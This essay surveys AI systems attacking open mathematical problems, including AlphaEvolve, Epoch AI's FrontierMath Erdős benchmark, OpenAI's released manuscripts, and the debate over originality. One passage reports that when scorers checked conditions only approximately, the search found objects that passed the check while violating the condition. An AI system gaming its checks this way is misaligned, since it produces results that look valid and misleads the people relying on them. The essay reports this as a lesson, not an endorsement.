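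AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method takes when applied twice. Novikov and colleagues, who built AlphaEvolve, also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. They reported that it matched the best known solution on about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth.

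According to the same researchers, AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples where FunSearch used millions. The systems differ in more than their language models, so the thousandfold saving can't all be attributed to the model. Novikov and colleagues therefore tested versions of AlphaEvolve with one part removed on two kinds of problem: multiplying grids of numbers, and packing as many equal spheres as possible around a central one. One version always started from the original program instead of from earlier successes, which amounts to repeated sampling. Another used only a small language model. Both did worse than the full system with the same amount of computation. A better model and accumulated feedback therefore each added something the other didn't, although the comparison covers two kinds of problem and only a few runs.

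Other researchers have since matched some of AlphaEvolve's results with models that anyone can download. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems. The two systems may have had different budgets, but the most advanced model isn't always necessary when the scorer gives good feedback.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, 2025) reports the broadest test of AlphaEvolve, on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution to most of them and improved on it for several. On some famous conjectures, such as Sidorenko's conjecture about graphs, it found the examples that mathematicians already thought were extreme, but no counterexample. That isn't necessarily a failure, since the conjectures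 may be true. It did poorly on some problems about prime numbers, even with hints from experts. When a scoring program checked a condition only approximately, the search tended to find objects that passed the check but violated the condition.

Writing a scorer that rewards the right thing can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. Part of the system's apparent ability in these experiments therefore comes from the experts.

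### Sixty-eight open problems with a fixed budget

By 2026, language models were also finding proofs. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. People had worked on the problem for 80 years. But companies rarely disclosed how many problems they had tried or how much they had spent. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the Fields Medalist Terence Tao, who complains in his lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that companies announce their successes but not their failures, so nobody can work out a success rate.

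FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark from Epoch AI, tests models on a fixed set of 68 conjectures, so their success rate can be calculated. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who keeps a website listing the many hundreds of problems Erdős posed, chose conjectures he considered especially interesting and difficult from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. A human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a leading journal. To solve one, a model has to prove or disprove it in Lean, without human help. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 of computation and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can run programs and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

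Epoch AI tested five models and published the results in September. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1) solved none.

Astra also attempted the conjectures again with larger budgets and different settings. Over all its attempts, it solved five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
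|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which Erdős dated to 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} works, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can fall below any such fraction if n is large enough. No single set could have refuted the conjecture, so scoring sets one at a time could not have settled it, however many were scored.

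Requiring a formal proof makes the test strict but also harder. The argument against the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the 18-page version could cite. A model might therefore find a correct proof but run out of money while translating it into Lean.

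### A better model or a larger budget

The benchmark scores alone can't establish that Astra was better than the other models. Two successes in 68 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%. If Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had been equally good and had solved two problems between them, Astra would have solved both about one time in four.

The repeated attempts are better evidence. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, each for less than $300, so its hit rate there is probably at least 60%. If the other four models each had a 60% hit rate, all four would fail only about one time in forty. Astra costs about twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it did better with roughly half as many tokens for the same money. On this problem, at least, the better model had a much higher hit rate.

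A larger budget helped too. Astra went from two solved conjectures to five as spending rose from roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run to over $220,000 for all the attempts together. The two budgets overlap slightly because Epoch AI didn't know Astra's prices in advance and used GPT-5.6 Sol's instead, which let the benchmark attempts spend over $500 each. Astra disproved problem 1 in that run for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left this result out of the official score.

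Nobody gave GPT-5.6 Sol eleven times the money, so the test can't tell us whether it would then have caught up with Astra.

Astra never solved 63 of the conjectures. It completed two to five attempts at each of 56 of these, and all 172 attempts failed. By the rule for a run of failures, its average hit rate on those 56 is probably below 2%. The rate for any one of them could be much higher, since even at a hit rate of 45%, five attempts in a row would all fail about one time in twenty. The rates for most could also be far lower. An attempt cost very roughly $1,100. The failures are compatible with a hit rate of 1%, which would put the cost of solving a conjecture at about $110,000, an amount a company could easily afford. They are also compatible with a hit rate of one in a million, which would put the cost at about a billion dollars.

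Hit rates varied enormously even among problems that one expert had picked for being hard. Extra attempts would therefore solve some conjectures quickly and make almost no difference to others, as with the benchmarks that Brown and colleagues sampled thousands of times. These attempts are also much less blind than single samples, because Astra could spend up to 72 hours testing ideas with a computer algebra system, reading papers and correcting the errors that Lean found.

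A newer model soon brought more progress than the extra spending had. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the problems, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release from OpenAI. This is fairly good evidence that Astra failed repeatedly because its own success rate per attempt was low, not because the problems are beyond AI systems in general. But OpenAI has not disclosed how many attempts its newer model made at those problems.

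### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

That release, on 6 October 2026, contained 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, organized into 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems and that most results came from one fixed procedure. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of ChatGPT that uses more computation.

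If the failures took as long as the successes, the whole project used about 12,000 hours. One system would need 16 months, but the problems are separate, so 4,000 copies working in parallel could finish in an afternoon. Three hours per problem is a modest amount of search. If the results hold up, they must be due mostly to the model's high hit rate, though a great deal of search during training may have produced that model.

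The model's success rate may differ from the 9% obtained by dividing 372 by 4,000, because a group can hold more than one result and because OpenAI published only what it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The company did not publish its prompts. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), several mathematicians suspect that the model also chose some of the questions, because they consider them too specific for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of. If so, the model was searching for problems it could solve as well as for solutions, which is much easier than solving a problem that somebody else has picked. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems on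 which the model failed.

Only about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated one argument and two other papers that depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some errors, possibly serious, in the proofs without a Lean version.

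Human readers are the only verifiers for those proofs, and they are slow and may not understand what they read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. In late November, a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, had still not been verified. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said in a Financial Times interview, republished in 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), that he didn't know whether anyone understood it.

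A Lean proof may not verify the argument in the paper it accompanies. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof attached. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team later found that the Lean code doesn't match the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid but different solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two proofs.

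The same article reports that on 26 October, OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis bears directly on brute force because it sets a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain kind of logic problem. If the disproof is right, algorithms can solve such problems faster than most computer scientists thought possible. OpenAI has released the model's output for experts to examine.

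### New ideas or recombination

Mathematicians disagree about whether these systems succeed by producing original ideas or by searching very widely through combinations of already published ones.

An early false claim made many mathematicians cautious about AI results. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, whose website lists the problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found published ones. The company's researchers then withdrew the claim, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. In August 2026, OpenAI presented ten new results from Astra and said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the model had generated the arguments. Experts told Scientific American that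 two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

The unit-distance result persuaded more people. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, called it a milestone. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said it was the first result from an autonomous AI that he found exciting in itself. Jacob Tsimerman, also at Toronto, had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that he was impressed and a colleague credited the model with "original ingenious ideas". In July, Tsimerman won the Fields Medal and said he expected AI to do mathematics better than mathematicians within two years, according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). The same week, he announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety, so he is no longer an outside observer.

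In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. 72news.ru still calls the proof "alleged", although it also cites a newspaper report that researchers had verified it. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because the argument rests on structures that people had built. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), written by an enthusiast for AI, mentions colleagues who think AI can never become creative enough to take over mathematics.

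Bloom's position is between these. He thinks many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure and required small changes to well-known techniques, but he calls the solutions to three famous ones, including the unit-distance conjecture, a watershed. He and Adamczewski add that experts can need a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one, and that even a famously difficult problem may be solvable with a small tweak that everyone had missed. For example, Bloom found Astra's proof of problem 548, a 1962 conjecture about graphs, surprisingly short and elegant, yet specialists had missed it for more than sixty years.

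I think the word "recombination" makes these results sound easier than they are. If a field has 100,000 usable results and a proof needs five of them, there are about 8 × 10²² ways to choose the five. A computer checking a billion combinations a second would need over two million years to try them all, and it would still have to assemble each set into an argument. A system that finds the right five in a few hours is not using brute force, even if all five were already known. It must have a very good sense of which ideas belong together, which is a large part of what people admire in a mathematician.

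But the critics may be right about a limit. If a system can only combine existing ideas, it will never solve a problem that needs a new concept, however many attempts it makes. A list of successes cannot rule this out, because the solved problems may not have needed a new concept.

The number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed an experiment that would address the question more directly. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes his "AlphaZero Test", which gives a theorem prover the elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture and withholds outside theory and data. The conjecture limits the size of a certain sequence of whole numbers. It is easy to state, but Pierre Deligne's proof in the 1970s relied on a large body of modern geometry, much of which others had developed. A system that proved it from scratch would have had to invent something equivalent or find a simpler route that everybody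 had missed. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a person working without that geometry would almost certainly fail too.

All these tests also start with a question that somebody has already asked. Litt says that in his own research, finding the crucial intermediate statements is often much harder than proving them. Tsimerman imagines an oracle that could settle any statement but could not make definitions, and expects a mathematician would immediately ask it a thousand questions. Such an oracle would remove almost all the work of proving statements, but somebody would still have to decide what to ask. No program can score a new definition the way it scores a cap set, because the definition's value depends on what people later do with it, which may take decades to become clear.
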